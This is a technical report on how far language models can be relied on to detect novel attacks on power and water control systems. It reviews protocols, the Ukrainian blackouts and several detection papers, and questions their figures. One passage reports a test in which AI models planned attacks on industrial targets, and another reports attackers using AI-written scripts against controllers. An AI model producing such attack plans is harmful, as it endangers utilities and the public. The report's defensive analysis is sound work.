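# Large language models for detecting novel and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and how far they can be relied on

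## Control networks, novel attacks and how intrusions are detected

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that reads a computer system's network traffic, logs or measurements and raises an alert when they look like an attack. In critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, water works and other services that a society cannot go without for long, some of the monitored computers operate physical equipment. Most intrusion detection systems are good at recognising attacks that somebody has already seen and described. In the past few years, researchers have tried to go further with large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can be directed by written instructions. They hope an LLM could read the data from a plant and flag a kind of intrusion nobody has seen before.

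### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and turbines. An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, sensors, operator screens and links that runs one industrial process. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system is an ICS that supervises equipment over long distances, such as a grid company's substations.

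Such a system is usually described with the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. In a water plant, level 0 holds the devices in direct contact with the process, such as a sensor that measures the height of water in a tank, a valve or a pump motor. Level 1 holds the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read the sensors and switch the pumps according to a fixed program. Level 2 holds the screens and alarm servers that operators use to supervise that one process. Level 3 covers the whole site and often includes a historian, a database of past measurements. A boundary separates these levels from the ordinary office systems, with workstations and printers at level 4 and company-wide email and personnel systems at level 5. A substation has the same layers, with breakers and instruments for measuring current and voltage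 at the bottom and protective relays and remote terminal units above them. Its operators may sit in a control centre many kilometres away.

Mathezer, in *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out that the model was not designed for security. It has lasted because it shows where to put protection. Devices at lower levels have more direct access to the process and fewer defences of their own, so they depend on the network around them. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 was once an "air gap", with no connection across it. That is now rare, because companies want plant data for billing and planning, so firewalls control the traffic instead. Some practitioners consider the model obsolete for this reason. Mathezer sides with those who still use it to sort devices by function, and this report uses it only for that purpose.

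The data a detector has to read also changes with the level, from measurements and short control messages at the lower levels to logs, alarms and eventually text higher up. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, write in joint guidance that predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

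### Why control networks differ from office networks

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is the reference work on how control systems differ from office systems. Control equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and whole control systems can run for more than 20. Vendors stop supporting the software long before the owner replaces it. The vendor and the operator both have to test any patch, and the operator may have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Many controllers have no spare memory or computing power for security software, and an owner who installs a third-party product without the vendor's approval can lose service support. A detector for a control network therefore usually has to work from copies of the traffic rather than run on the controllers.

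The risk of physical harm also changes the priorities. In an office, the main worry is the confidentiality and integrity of data, and rebooting a machine is a normal remedy. In a plant, safety comes first, and stopping a component may itself cause an accident. NIST's rule is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A detector that wrongly blocks a command to a breaker or a chlorine pump may cause the harm it was meant to prevent, whereas wrongly blocking an email is a nuisance.

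Control network traffic is more regular than office traffic, which varies with what people are doing, and this helps the defender. On a control network, the same few devices exchange the same kinds of message at the same intervals every day, and a new device rarely appears.

Modbus, which dates from 1979, is one of two families of messages that recur in the research. It is a very simple protocol in which a supervising computer asks a controller to read or write certain numbered memory locations, and the controller answers. The message carries an operation code, an address and some values. To know whether location 12 holds a tank level or a pump speed, one needs the plant's own documentation. The survey *Exploring the emerging role of large language models in smart grid cybersecurity* (Ibrahim and Kashef, 2025) notes that Modbus also has no built-in security. A controller therefore cannot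 tell from the basic protocol whether a well-formed command came from an authorised sender.

IEC 61850 is a newer family of standards for substations, with structured names for equipment and data. Its GOOSE (Generic Object Oriented Substation Event) messages carry events such as "trip this breaker". A relay repeatedly broadcasts its current state with one counter that goes up when the state changes and another that goes up with each repetition, so a receiver can detect missing messages. Its sampled value messages carry a continuous stream of digitised current and voltage readings, commonly 4,000 a second for each stream on a 50 Hz grid.

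Deadlines at this level are in milliseconds, and the standard's strictest class for trip messages allows about three. A language model that took half a second to answer would be far too late to stop a false trip, and 2,000 more readings would have arrived on a single stream by then. Any LLM used in a substation therefore has to work alongside the protection system rather than inside it.

### The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

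On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The fullest public reconstruction is SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016); E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats. The attackers moved down the Purdue levels, starting in the office networks with deceptive emails that carried malware called BlackEnergy 3. They collected passwords in those networks, entered the control networks over the companies' own remote-access connections, and appear to have had access for more than six months. Then they opened the breakers from the operators' screens. The analysts counted at least 27 substations offline but thought this was an undercount, and one company's own notice listed 30. The attackers also slowed the recovery by wiping computers and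 disabling communication devices at substations. Power still came back within hours because staff switched to manual operation.

The analysts are emphatic that people caused the outage by operating the control system as its operators would. The malware gave access and delayed the repair, but it could not cause the outage on its own. "There was no observed exploit code in this incident", they write, meaning that they saw no program built to take advantage of a software flaw. The official US alert, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, is more cautious and treats the role of BlackEnergy as unknown. Its investigators worked from interviews with staff at six organisations and could not review the technical evidence independently. Both accounts say the attackers used legitimate passwords and ordinary remote-control tools.

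A year later, on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation in Kyiv went down, and this time software sent the switching commands. The security firm ESET named the malware Industroyer, and another firm, Dragos, named it CrashOverride. Dragos confirmed in its June 2017 report, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, that the malware had caused the outage, while ESET's researchers thought this likely but not yet confirmed, as C4ISRNET (2017) reported. Later accounts generally treat it as settled. More importantly, ESET found that the malware used the industrial protocols, including IEC 61850, as their designers intended, according to a quotation published by Tripwire, also a security company. The attackers therefore needed software that could send valid commands, rather than a flaw in the protocols.

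### Signatures, baselines and what each one misses

Signature-based detection looks for matches to descriptions of known attacks. For example, CISA's alert on the 2015 blackout recommends that operators search their machines with a published signature for the BlackEnergy malware. Signatures are fast, well-written ones produce few false alarms, and the alert names the threat. But somebody must first have caught and analysed a sample. Dragos learned of the Kyiv malware from ESET on 8 June 2017, almost six months after the Kyiv blackout, so a utility is unlikely to have had a signature for it on the night. The 2015 case is worse for signatures. CISA observes that any remote-access malware would have served the attackers as well as BlackEnergy did, so they could have avoided a BlackEnergy signature by using a different tool. Once they were using real passwords, there was no malicious file left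 to match.

Anomaly-based detection builds a baseline of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it does not depend on the attack having been seen before. Mathezer recommends it at the boundaries between levels because control networks are relatively static. It might well have helped in 2015. Working from press reports, SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the companies could continually monitor their control networks, and they suggest watching the number, length and timing of remote connections.

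A baseline is not enough, for two reasons. First, most unusual events are not attacks. Storms, maintenance, failing sensors and newly installed pumps all disturb the pattern, and an alert that only flags an event as unusual leaves an engineer to find out why. Second, an attack may not look unusual early enough for detection to be useful. For example, it is normal for an operator's workstation to open a breaker. Dozens of breakers opening at three companies within half an hour is plainly abnormal, but by then customers have already lost power.

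Two other designs fall between these. In specification-based detection, engineers write down what the protocol and the plant permit, and the software flags any breach. This can detect a new attack only if the attack breaks one of those rules. The other design, far more common in the research literature, is a classifier, a machine-learning model that learns from examples labelled "attack" and "normal". Unlike a fixed signature, it can generalise a little beyond its examples. How far it generalises has to be tested, and a good score on attacks like those in its training data is not enough to show this.

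### Three tasks that share the word "zero-day"

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which no fix exists when attackers learn of it. Discussions of zero-days tend to conflate three different tasks.

Finding such a flaw involves examining program code. This can happen before any attack, and a tester can often confirm the flaw by making the program fail.

Defenders may detect an attack that uses an unknown flaw by noticing its effects in traffic, logs or measurements, even though they cannot describe the flaw. For example, a server may crash, or a controller may open a connection it has never opened before.

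An intruder who misuses legitimate tools and commands has a real password and sends valid commands, so there is no flaw to detect. Whether an action is an attack depends on who is behind it, when it happens and what it is for, and much of that information is not in the message.

The 2015 blackout falls under misuse of legitimate tools. The 2016 blackout is a mixed case, because the malware was new but the commands were ordinary. A model's success at finding flaws in source code is therefore weak evidence that it would have detected either attack.

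Many research papers also use "zero-day attack" for any type of attack held out of the training data. Under this convention, a crude flood of traffic, a method known for decades, counts as zero-day if the model never saw one during training. This is a reasonable way to test generalisation, but it supports a much smaller claim than a grid operator would take the phrase to mean. From here on, a zero-day attack is one of a kind that the detector has no signature for and was not trained on. How much each result shows depends on how different the held-out attack was from those in the training data.

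### AI-assisted attacks on utilities in 2026

The best official source is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory published in August 2026 by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). The agencies warn that unnamed attackers are using AI to write scripts that target these controllers, which are widely used in energy, water, manufacturing and other sectors. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation, and do not report damage. They consider the use of AI an evolution in the attackers' capabilities because it reduces the skill and time such work requires. The weaknesses are old: controllers exposed to the internet, default passwords and known flaws that owners have not patched.

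Press coverage was more dramatic than the advisory. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* used the phrase "unprecedented scale" in its headline, although the advisory gives no count of affected sites. Starks (2026) wrote in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* that such targeting "could be a first".

Attacks did cause disruption that summer. TechRadar mentions a July attack on the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers altered water pressure in some American towns, leading officials to issue precautionary boil-water notices. Sabin also relays a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the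 wider supply. She connects the AI-written scripts to the water incidents through the type of device involved, which suggests but does not establish that AI caused the disruption. The experts she interviewed thought AI was making familiar break-ins quicker and cheaper rather than changing how they work.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test by the security company Frenos, which gave ten unnamed AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three of the ten produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The other seven did much worse, including three that Frenos also placed at the frontier, which succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. The test covered only planning, not attacks on a working plant, and Frenos sells security to this industry. Still, the result fits the agencies' point about skill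 and time.

Much of this resembles 2015, which matters for detection. Attackers enter through known weaknesses, then use software that reads and writes controller memory through the controller's own protocol. The agencies therefore advise operators to establish a baseline of legitimate behaviour and look for departures from it, such as connections from machines that engineers do not normally use, commands outside maintenance windows, and configuration changes with no matching work order.

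### What a language model might add

A conventional anomaly detector can flag a change to a controller's settings at 02:10. To learn whether the change was legitimate, somebody has to find and read the maintenance ticket and judge whether it covers that device and that hour. The ticket is free text, as are shift logs, equipment manuals and most reports on earlier attacks. An LLM is attractive because it can in principle read all of them alongside the alert.

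Ibrahim and Kashef base the general case for LLMs on three weaknesses of existing machine-learning detectors. These detectors need large sets of labelled examples, which utilities lack because they have recorded few attacks, they adapt poorly as attackers change their methods, and they give little explanation for their results. A general LLM has already learned about protocols and past intrusions from its training text, so it may need few or no local examples. An operator can describe a new pattern to it in a sentence, and it can give reasons for its results in plain language. These possible advantages still need testing. Ibrahim and Kashef described the use of LLMs in smart-grid security as largely unexplored in early 2025, and they warn of hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible statement that its evidence does not support. A fluent but invented reason may be worse than none,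 because it can persuade a tired analyst.

Papers in this field use the term LLM for different kinds of model, so a reader also has to check which kind each paper covers. In some, researchers prompt a large general model, which means giving it instructions and perhaps a few examples without changing its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Many others apply the term to compact language models such as DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters, or GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million. The largest current models are thousands of times bigger. Researchers usually fine-tune the compact models, which means training them further on labelled examples of the task.

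DistilBERT differs from an LLM in more than size. CISA and ASD's ACSC define an LLM as a model that takes a prompt in natural language and generates a response people can understand. DistilBERT is usually used as a classifier, which doesn't fit that definition because it outputs a label. It needs labelled attacks to learn from, it doesn't explain its output, and users can't describe a new threat to it in a sentence. It may still be an excellent detector, and it is small enough to run inside a plant. However, its results are not evidence for the three advantages above, nor do a large prompted model's results show that a small, fast model would do as well.

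### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 messages, of which 100 belong to attacks, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The ten it missed are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

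Papers often report accuracy first, which is the share of all verdicts that are correct. This detector's accuracy is 98.9%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%, so accuracy alone is close to useless when attacks are rare. The F1 score, also common, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is 0.62 here. It is more informative than accuracy, but like precision it depends on the base rate. The base rate in a real control network is far lower than in this table, so most alarms there are false even for a detector with excellent test results.

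What counts as an item also matters. It may be a single message, ten seconds of traffic, an alert or a whole computer. A detector that misses ten out of a hundred attack messages may still have caught every intrusion, if each produced many messages, or it may have missed one intrusion completely, if those ten were all it produced.

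## Classifying the messages on a control network

A Modbus message is a short string of bytes, so someone has to choose which parts to write out as text for a language model. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, chose six. They gave the text to GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, without training it for the task, and asked for one of two labels, "normal" or "critical". Their system only reads copies of the traffic and cannot block anything, so a "critical" label flags the message for a person to check.

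### From six fields to a label

The table shows how two messages move through the scheme. The routine request is Kong and colleagues' example. The error reply is invented, but it uses a function code and a timing band that they give as an example of critical traffic.

| Field | Meaning | Routine request | Error reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | Direction | C2S, to the controller | S2C, from the controller |
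| FC | Function code, the operation | 003, read registers | 129, a refused read |
| UNIT | Device number | U1 | U1 |
| LEN | Length band | B2 (14 bytes) | B1 |
| IAT | Band for the time since the last message | B4 (87 milliseconds) | B3 |
| EX | Exception (error) code | 0, none | 2, no such address |

The software sets the boundaries of the length and timing bands from a training portion of the recorded traffic. This step needs no labelled attacks. The routine request then becomes `DIR:C2S FC:003 UNIT:U1 LEN:B2 IAT:B4 EX:0`, and GPT-4o receives only this line about it.

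The prompt tells GPT-4o to act as a security analyst for a power grid and gives it three principles. The first is that reading is normal unless it happens impossibly fast, whereas writing changes equipment and is critical unless the context is clear. The second is that machines communicate at regular intervals, so bursts and long silences are suspicious. The third is that undefined function codes are critical, while error codes usually mean a failing device or somebody probing for addresses that do not exist. The prompt also includes a few example messages with each label, and GPT-4o must consider how many small changes would turn the new message into one of them. It returns a label, a confidence figure and a one-sentence reason, but only the label counts towards the results.

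Under these principles the routine request should be classified as normal because it is a read and has no error, although the long gap before it counts slightly against that label. The error reply should be classified as critical. A Modbus controller that refuses a request answers with the request's function code plus 128, so 129 means it refused a request with code 1, which reads on/off outputs. An operator's screen with an outdated address list would cause the same reply, so the "critical" label cannot be taken to mean "attack".

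Kong and colleagues fixed the model's settings so that the same line always gets the same label. The classifier therefore amounts to a fairly small lookup table. Two directions, four length bands and five timing bands give 40 combinations for each mix of function code, device and error code. A plant with a few devices and a handful of function codes might produce several hundred distinct lines. An engineer could review the model's label for every line before relying on any of the labels.

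### Results on two public datasets

The LeMay dataset, published in 2016, contains Modbus traffic from a SCADA test network. The CIC Modbus 2023 dataset comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (Omar, 2026) says its traffic was generated by a substation simulated in software, and that it includes nine attack types but lacks the timing jitter, noise and other protocols of a real site.

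Kong and colleagues compared GPT-4o with four detectors that they trained on labelled messages from the same datasets. The detectors were LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees; logistic regression, a simple statistical model; a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), a type of neural network; and DistilBERT, the compact language model, which read the same lines of text as GPT-4o. The last column below is not in their paper but is calculated from their other figures.

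| Detector | LeMay accuracy | LeMay recall | CIC accuracy | CIC recall | Share of critical traffic the CIC row implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9993 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.882 | 19.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9965 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.861 | 22.3% |
| KAN | 0.9972 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.873 | 21.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.9965 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.879 | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.963 | 41.1% |

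On LeMay, GPT-4o caught every critical message without any training, but the trained detectors were still better. All of GPT-4o's errors were false alarms, about 178 for every 10,000 messages examined, compared with about seven for LightGBM.

On CIC, GPT-4o appears to win clearly, missing under 4% of critical messages where LightGBM missed almost 12%. However, the published figures do not fit together. Accuracy, recall and F1 between them determine what share of the test messages was critical:

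share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2 × recall × (1 − F1))

For LightGBM, with an F1 of 0.9341, this gives 0.9341 × 0.0244 ÷ (2 × 0.8824 × 0.0659), or about 20%. For GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.9804, it gives 0.9804 × 0.0158 ÷ (2 × 0.9625 × 0.0196), or about 41%. Kong and colleagues write that they tested every method on the same complete test set, so the share must be the same for all of them. Even the shares calculated for the four baselines differ by more than rounding can explain.

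The paper's text adds to the doubt by describing GPT-4o's errors on CIC as mostly false alarms, when the published row implies that about 97% were missed attacks. One wrong F1 figure might explain much of this. If 20% of the traffic was critical and GPT-4o's accuracy and recall are right, its F1 would be about 0.96, still ahead of LightGBM. If GPT-4o was tested on different data, the rows cannot be compared. So the CIC results do not establish that a prompted model beats trained ones. The LeMay rows deserve more weight because they imply shares between 54% and 58%, which is close to what rounding allows.

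The CIC labels are also a problem. Omar notes that the dataset does not label individual messages, so Kong and colleagues labelled as critical every message inside time windows taken from the attack logs. Omar also notes that routine polling continues during the attacks. A harmless poll inside a window therefore counts as critical even if its six fields match those of a poll from an hour earlier. A classifier that reads only those fields could not tell the two apart. Recall on this dataset therefore partly measures how well the fields indicate whether a message was sent during an attack window.

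### What the six fields leave out

The encoding omits the register address and the value, so the model has no information about which equipment a command affects or what it would do. For example, an operator might adjust a chlorine dose within its normal range, and an intruder might later set it to a dangerous level. Both messages are writes of the same length to the same device. If they also fall in the same timing band, they produce the same line, and GPT-4o has to flag both or pass both. The prompt says to treat "unsolicited" writes as suspicious, but the line does not show whether anyone requested the change. At a plant where writes are routine, the owner would probably relax that principle to reduce the alarms, and the harmful write would then pass too.

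Falsified readings are harder to detect, because they need no write command. A controller's reply to a poll can have the same function code, length and timing whether the tank level it reports is true or false.

The encoding also keeps the direction of a message but drops the sender's address and the time of day. A model given only these six fields therefore cannot check for unfamiliar machines or for commands sent outside maintenance windows, both of which the US agencies' August 2026 advisory recommends looking for. An unfamiliar computer that reads registers at an ordinary pace would look normal.

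Finally, GPT-4o receives each message on its own. The prompt asks it to judge rhythm, which it can't do from a single gap between messages. A genuine message that somebody recorded and resent later can also look valid by itself, and only the messages around it would show that it was out of place.

GPT-4o was almost two years old when the paper appeared. A newer model might apply the principles better, but it still could not distinguish two messages that the encoding has made identical. The remedy is to add fields, such as the sender, the last few messages, and the register's purpose and permitted range from the plant's documentation. This would complicate the scheme, since the lookup table would grow quickly and somebody would have to maintain the documentation for each site. The original six fields are a reasonable start for the attacks in public datasets. Omar cites earlier work that ranked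 function code and message length among the most useful fields for detecting Modbus attacks.

### GOOSE and sampled values

Research on substation messages began earlier, with ordinary chatbots. In *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Cybersecurity of Smart Grid Applications*, Zaboli, Choi and colleagues (2023) put GOOSE and sampled value messages from a laboratory testbed into tables and asked ChatGPT 4.0, Claude 2 and Google Bard to find the anomalies. They used "training" to mean giving the chatbot written rules, such as that any change in the data must raise the state counter by one and reset the repetition counter to zero.

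ChatGPT did best. Without rules, it found 78% of the GOOSE anomalies and wrongly flagged 48% of the normal messages. With all the rules, it found 98% and wrongly flagged 4%. On sampled values, adding all the rules raised its recall from 70% to 97% and cut its false positive rate from 50% to zero. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 80 messages. For GOOSE, that means 55 anomalies and 25 normal messages, so a 4% false positive rate is one message.

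In a follow-up paper, *A Novel Generative AI-Based Framework for Anomaly Detection in Multicast Messages*, Zaboli, Choi and colleagues (2024) put the rules into a structured dialogue with Anthropic's Claude. With all the rules, Claude's accuracy was 97.5%, the same as ChatGPT's under the older method. The gain was larger without any rules, where Claude's accuracy on GOOSE messages rose from 67.5% to 91.25%. But these figures are consistent with 55 anomalies in 80 messages for the older method and 40 to 45 for the new one, so the two methods were probably not given the same test.

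The follow-up also prints the rules as two short algorithms, which weakens the case for using a chatbot. A program that runs them, known as a specification-based detector, gives the same answer every time and needs very little computing power. Writing the rules correctly is harder. As printed, the GOOSE algorithm flags any message whose repetition counter is not one higher than the previous message's. Every genuine state change resets that counter, so the algorithm would raise an alarm whenever a breaker opened. An LLM may be useful for drafting such rules and catching mistakes like this one, but there is little reason to have it apply them to each message.

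Later researchers mostly turned to compact models. In *FDIFormer*, Wijethunga, Ul Hassan and Sohrabi (2026) addressed the missing history by combining five consecutive GOOSE messages from one device into a single text. They fine-tuned seven compact models on a dataset of 46,551 messages from three protection devices, recorded in 11 normal and nine attack scenarios. They kept whole scenarios out of training so that the models could not score well by recognising neighbouring messages from the same recording.

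This stricter test produced much lower scores. Wijethunga and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for chance performance. Their best model, GraphCodeBERT, scored 0.595. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, scored 0.604 with 36 features designed by experts. (GPT-4o's LeMay result works out at about 0.96 on this measure, but the protocol and kind of test were different.) When the test attacks altered only values and not the message structure, GraphCodeBERT fell to 0.455 and XGBoost to 0.465. The text records whether the contents varied, but not what the values mean for the substation. The Modbus scheme has much the same gap.

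The method still relies partly on expert knowledge, although Wijethunga and colleagues present the near-tie as a success for doing without expert features. Someone who knew GOOSE had to decide what to include in the text, which contains counter changes, reset flags, anomaly flags and a hint about the likely type of attack. Wijethunga and colleagues acknowledge that the hint draws on the same 36 features. Pre-training does seem to help, since XGBoost scored only 0.462 when it used word statistics from the same text.

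### Prompting or fine-tuning with few labelled attacks

Prompting is attractive because utilities have few labelled attacks, and Kong and colleagues' LeMay result shows that it can work on at least one test network. Newer models also read substation traffic well. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) includes 30 tasks on reading recorded IEC 61850 traffic. GPT-5.1 solved 85% of them with general tools and 93% with tools made for the protocols, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano solved 23% and 33%. These tasks test whether a model can find and interpret facts in a recording, which is necessary but far from sufficient for detecting attacks.

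Even with prompting, the owner still needs labelled attacks to test whether the prompt works. Kong and colleagues adjusted the list of warning signs slightly for each dataset, and a utility would have to do the same for its own network. *From Flows to Words* (2025), a study of prompted models on general network traffic, warns that small changes in a prompt can affect the results and that an uncalibrated model may give nearly everything the same label. Without known attacks to test on, an owner whose model labels everything normal could wrongly conclude that the network is not under attack.

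According to the survey *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), fine-tuning can make smaller models perform as well as larger ones, and a small model is easier to run inside a plant. *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (2025) fine-tunes BERT, a compact model, on mixed industrial traffic, with records written as field names and values, and includes Modbus device numbers in its reports. But fine-tuning a model to recognise attacks requires labelled examples, and full fine-tuning may be the wrong choice when there are very few.

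The most useful evidence comes from Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Zero-shot GOOSE Anomaly Detection*. They used 30,000 GOOSE records from a substation testbed, with ample normal traffic but only ten training examples for each of 14 attack types. Fine-tuned DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.936. F1 rose to 0.982 when they instead used an unmodified DistilBERT to turn each message into a list of numbers and trained a simple conventional classifier on those numbers. Their own, far more elaborate system got the same score.

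Li and colleagues then held some attack types out of training. Recall was 0.49 for fine-tuned DistilBERT, 0.84 for the unchanged version with the simple classifier, 0.90 for Mistral-7B, a larger open model, and 0.92 for their own system. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of attacks seems to have made the small model worse at recognising others. The held-out types were often closely related to the training types, though, as with two versions of message flooding, one of which made up about a third of all the records. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes another way to detect unseen attacks, in which a model adapts to recent messages in its input without retraining.

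Fine-tuning can also reduce missed anomalies but increase false alarms. Liu, Wu and Liu (2025) used simulated grid measurements rather than messages in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*. Training on 1,200 labelled samples, half of them anomalous, raised their model's recall from 64.5% to 99% but lowered its precision from 89.6% to 72.3%.

A site can also avoid attack labels by training an autoencoder on its normal traffic. This neural network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary messages, and it raises an alarm when it rebuilds a message badly. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) trains such detectors only on real operational traffic. In *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, Moore (2026) found that a random forest, a conventional classifier trained on labelled attacks, detected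 attacks best, with an F1 of 0.95. However, it took 21.8 milliseconds per prediction, and the limit is under four. Where labels are scarce, Moore recommends autoencoders that follow the sequence of messages.

For a site with months of normal traffic and few labelled attacks, written protocol rules and an autoencoder are probably the better first detectors. A prompted LLM can then examine the messages they flag, using the sender, register and recent messages as context. Once testbed exercises have produced even ten examples of each attack, the site can test the prompt properly and try a simple classifier on top of an unchanged compact model. Full fine-tuning makes more sense later, when the site has enough varied examples to reserve whole scenarios for testing.

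## Judging whether physical measurements are faulty or falsified

A well-formed Modbus reply can carry a false tank level, but the plant itself offers a second check. Suppose water enters a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres at 6 cubic metres an hour while the outlet is shut. The level then has to rise by one centimetre a minute, because

rise in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

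If the level reading stays flat for ten minutes, something is wrong, and detecting this doesn't require an example of an attack. If someone alters only one reading, it will conflict with the others.

The check cannot always tell a stuck sensor from a leak or a falsified reading, because all three can break the equation in the same way. It also doesn't help when the readings are true, as in the 2015 attack in Ukraine, where the breakers really did open and the measurements that followed were genuine.

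### A relay that must tell a fault from a forgery

Grid companies already protect large transformers with a check of this kind, the current differential relay, which compares the currents on the transformer's two sides. These should match once the relay has adjusted for the transformer's ratio. A short circuit inside the transformer makes them differ, and the relay opens the breakers to disconnect it. In a digital substation, the relay receives the current measurements as sampled value messages, so an intruder who falsifies those from one side can create the same difference and get a healthy transformer disconnected. Because the attack exploits the physical check itself, a second detector has to assess whether the difference looks like a real fault.

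*Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (Saber, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses compact language models to distinguish real faults from falsified measurements. Saber and colleagues simulated a standard test system with four generators, each feeding the grid through its own transformer and relay, and produced about 50,000 labelled cases, including three kinds of short circuit and three kinds of false-data attack. Each case covers 20 milliseconds and contains 32 readings of each of six currents (three phases on each side of the transformer), or 192 numbers. Software scales the numbers to between 0 and 1, rounds them and writes them as text after labels such as "phase A on transformer input side". The team fine-tuned DistilBERT on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The model runs only after the relay has been triggered, and it labels each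 case a fault or an attack.

They compared it with GPT-2 and ten conventional methods. The best of these were a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a convolutional neural network (CNN), both ordinary neural networks that take the numbers directly as input.

| Model | Attacks detected | Attacks detected when a timing error is added | Accuracy with heavy measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.62% | 97.20% | 89.61% |
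| GPT-2 | 97.06% | 96.64% | 97.82% |
| GRU | 96.98% | 97.24% | 99.77% |
| CNN | 96.48% | 96.48% | 99.73% |

On clean data, none of the four mistook a real fault for an attack.

DistilBERT's lead in the first column is too small to mean much. The percentages fit 17 missed attacks out of 715 for DistilBERT and 24 out of 796 for the GRU. The different totals suggest that the language models and the conventional methods were not tested on the same cases. Even if they were, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

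DistilBERT's loss of accuracy under noise is more serious than it looks. The heaviest noise tested was about 3% of the size of the signal. Attacks make up only about 7% of the test cases, so a model that missed every attack would still be 93% accurate. DistilBERT was 89.61% accurate, so it must also have labelled real faults as attacks, at least 4% of them if the mix of cases was unchanged. Saber and colleagues call the loss slight and recommend high-precision instruments. The GRU had no measurable loss of accuracy.

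DistilBERT may also have received only part of each text. It accepts at most 512 tokens, the pieces into which software splits a text. Its standard tokenizer, which Saber and colleagues used, splits "0.45" into three tokens ("0", "." and "45"). At that rate, the 192 readings need at least 576 tokens, not counting any labels. The paper gives an average length of 512, as expected if the software cut every text off at the limit. If so, the model never received some of the output-side currents, although the task is to compare the two sides. GPT-2 has room for the whole text and did no better, so the simulated attacks may be recognisable without the full comparison.

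The language model's knowledge of English seems to contribute little. Removing the labels for phase and side cut DistilBERT's detection rate to 94.56%, but so did listing the same labelled currents in a different order. Saber and colleagues place more emphasis on interpretability. They plot the model's attention scores, which show how strongly it weighted each part of the input, and in their example the highest scores fall where the attack begins. An engineer might find that useful, but the scores don't explain why the model classified the input as an attack, and standard methods can produce similar plots for a GRU or a CNN. On this evidence a utility would do better with the GRU.

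The larger question is what the verdict should control. Saber and colleagues describe the model as a complement to primary protection, but they also write that the trip command "can be blocked" when the model flags an attack. A detector that can cancel a trip is part of the protection, and its two possible errors have very different consequences. If it misses an attack, the grid loses a healthy transformer, as it would have without the model. That is serious, especially if several are disconnected at once, but staff can reconnect them. If it blocks a genuine trip, current keeps flowing into a short circuit until slower backup protection disconnects a wider area. By then the transformer may be destroyed, and replacing a large one can take more than a year.

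Making no errors on roughly 10,000 simulated faults is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and that bound applies only to faults like those in the simulation. Speed is less of an obstacle. The model took 5.39 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, and these relays have two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid, though protection engineers would want the worst-case time rather than the average. It would be safer to let the relay trip and give the model's verdict to the operator, who then has to decide whether the transformer can go back into service.

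### General models reading raw numbers

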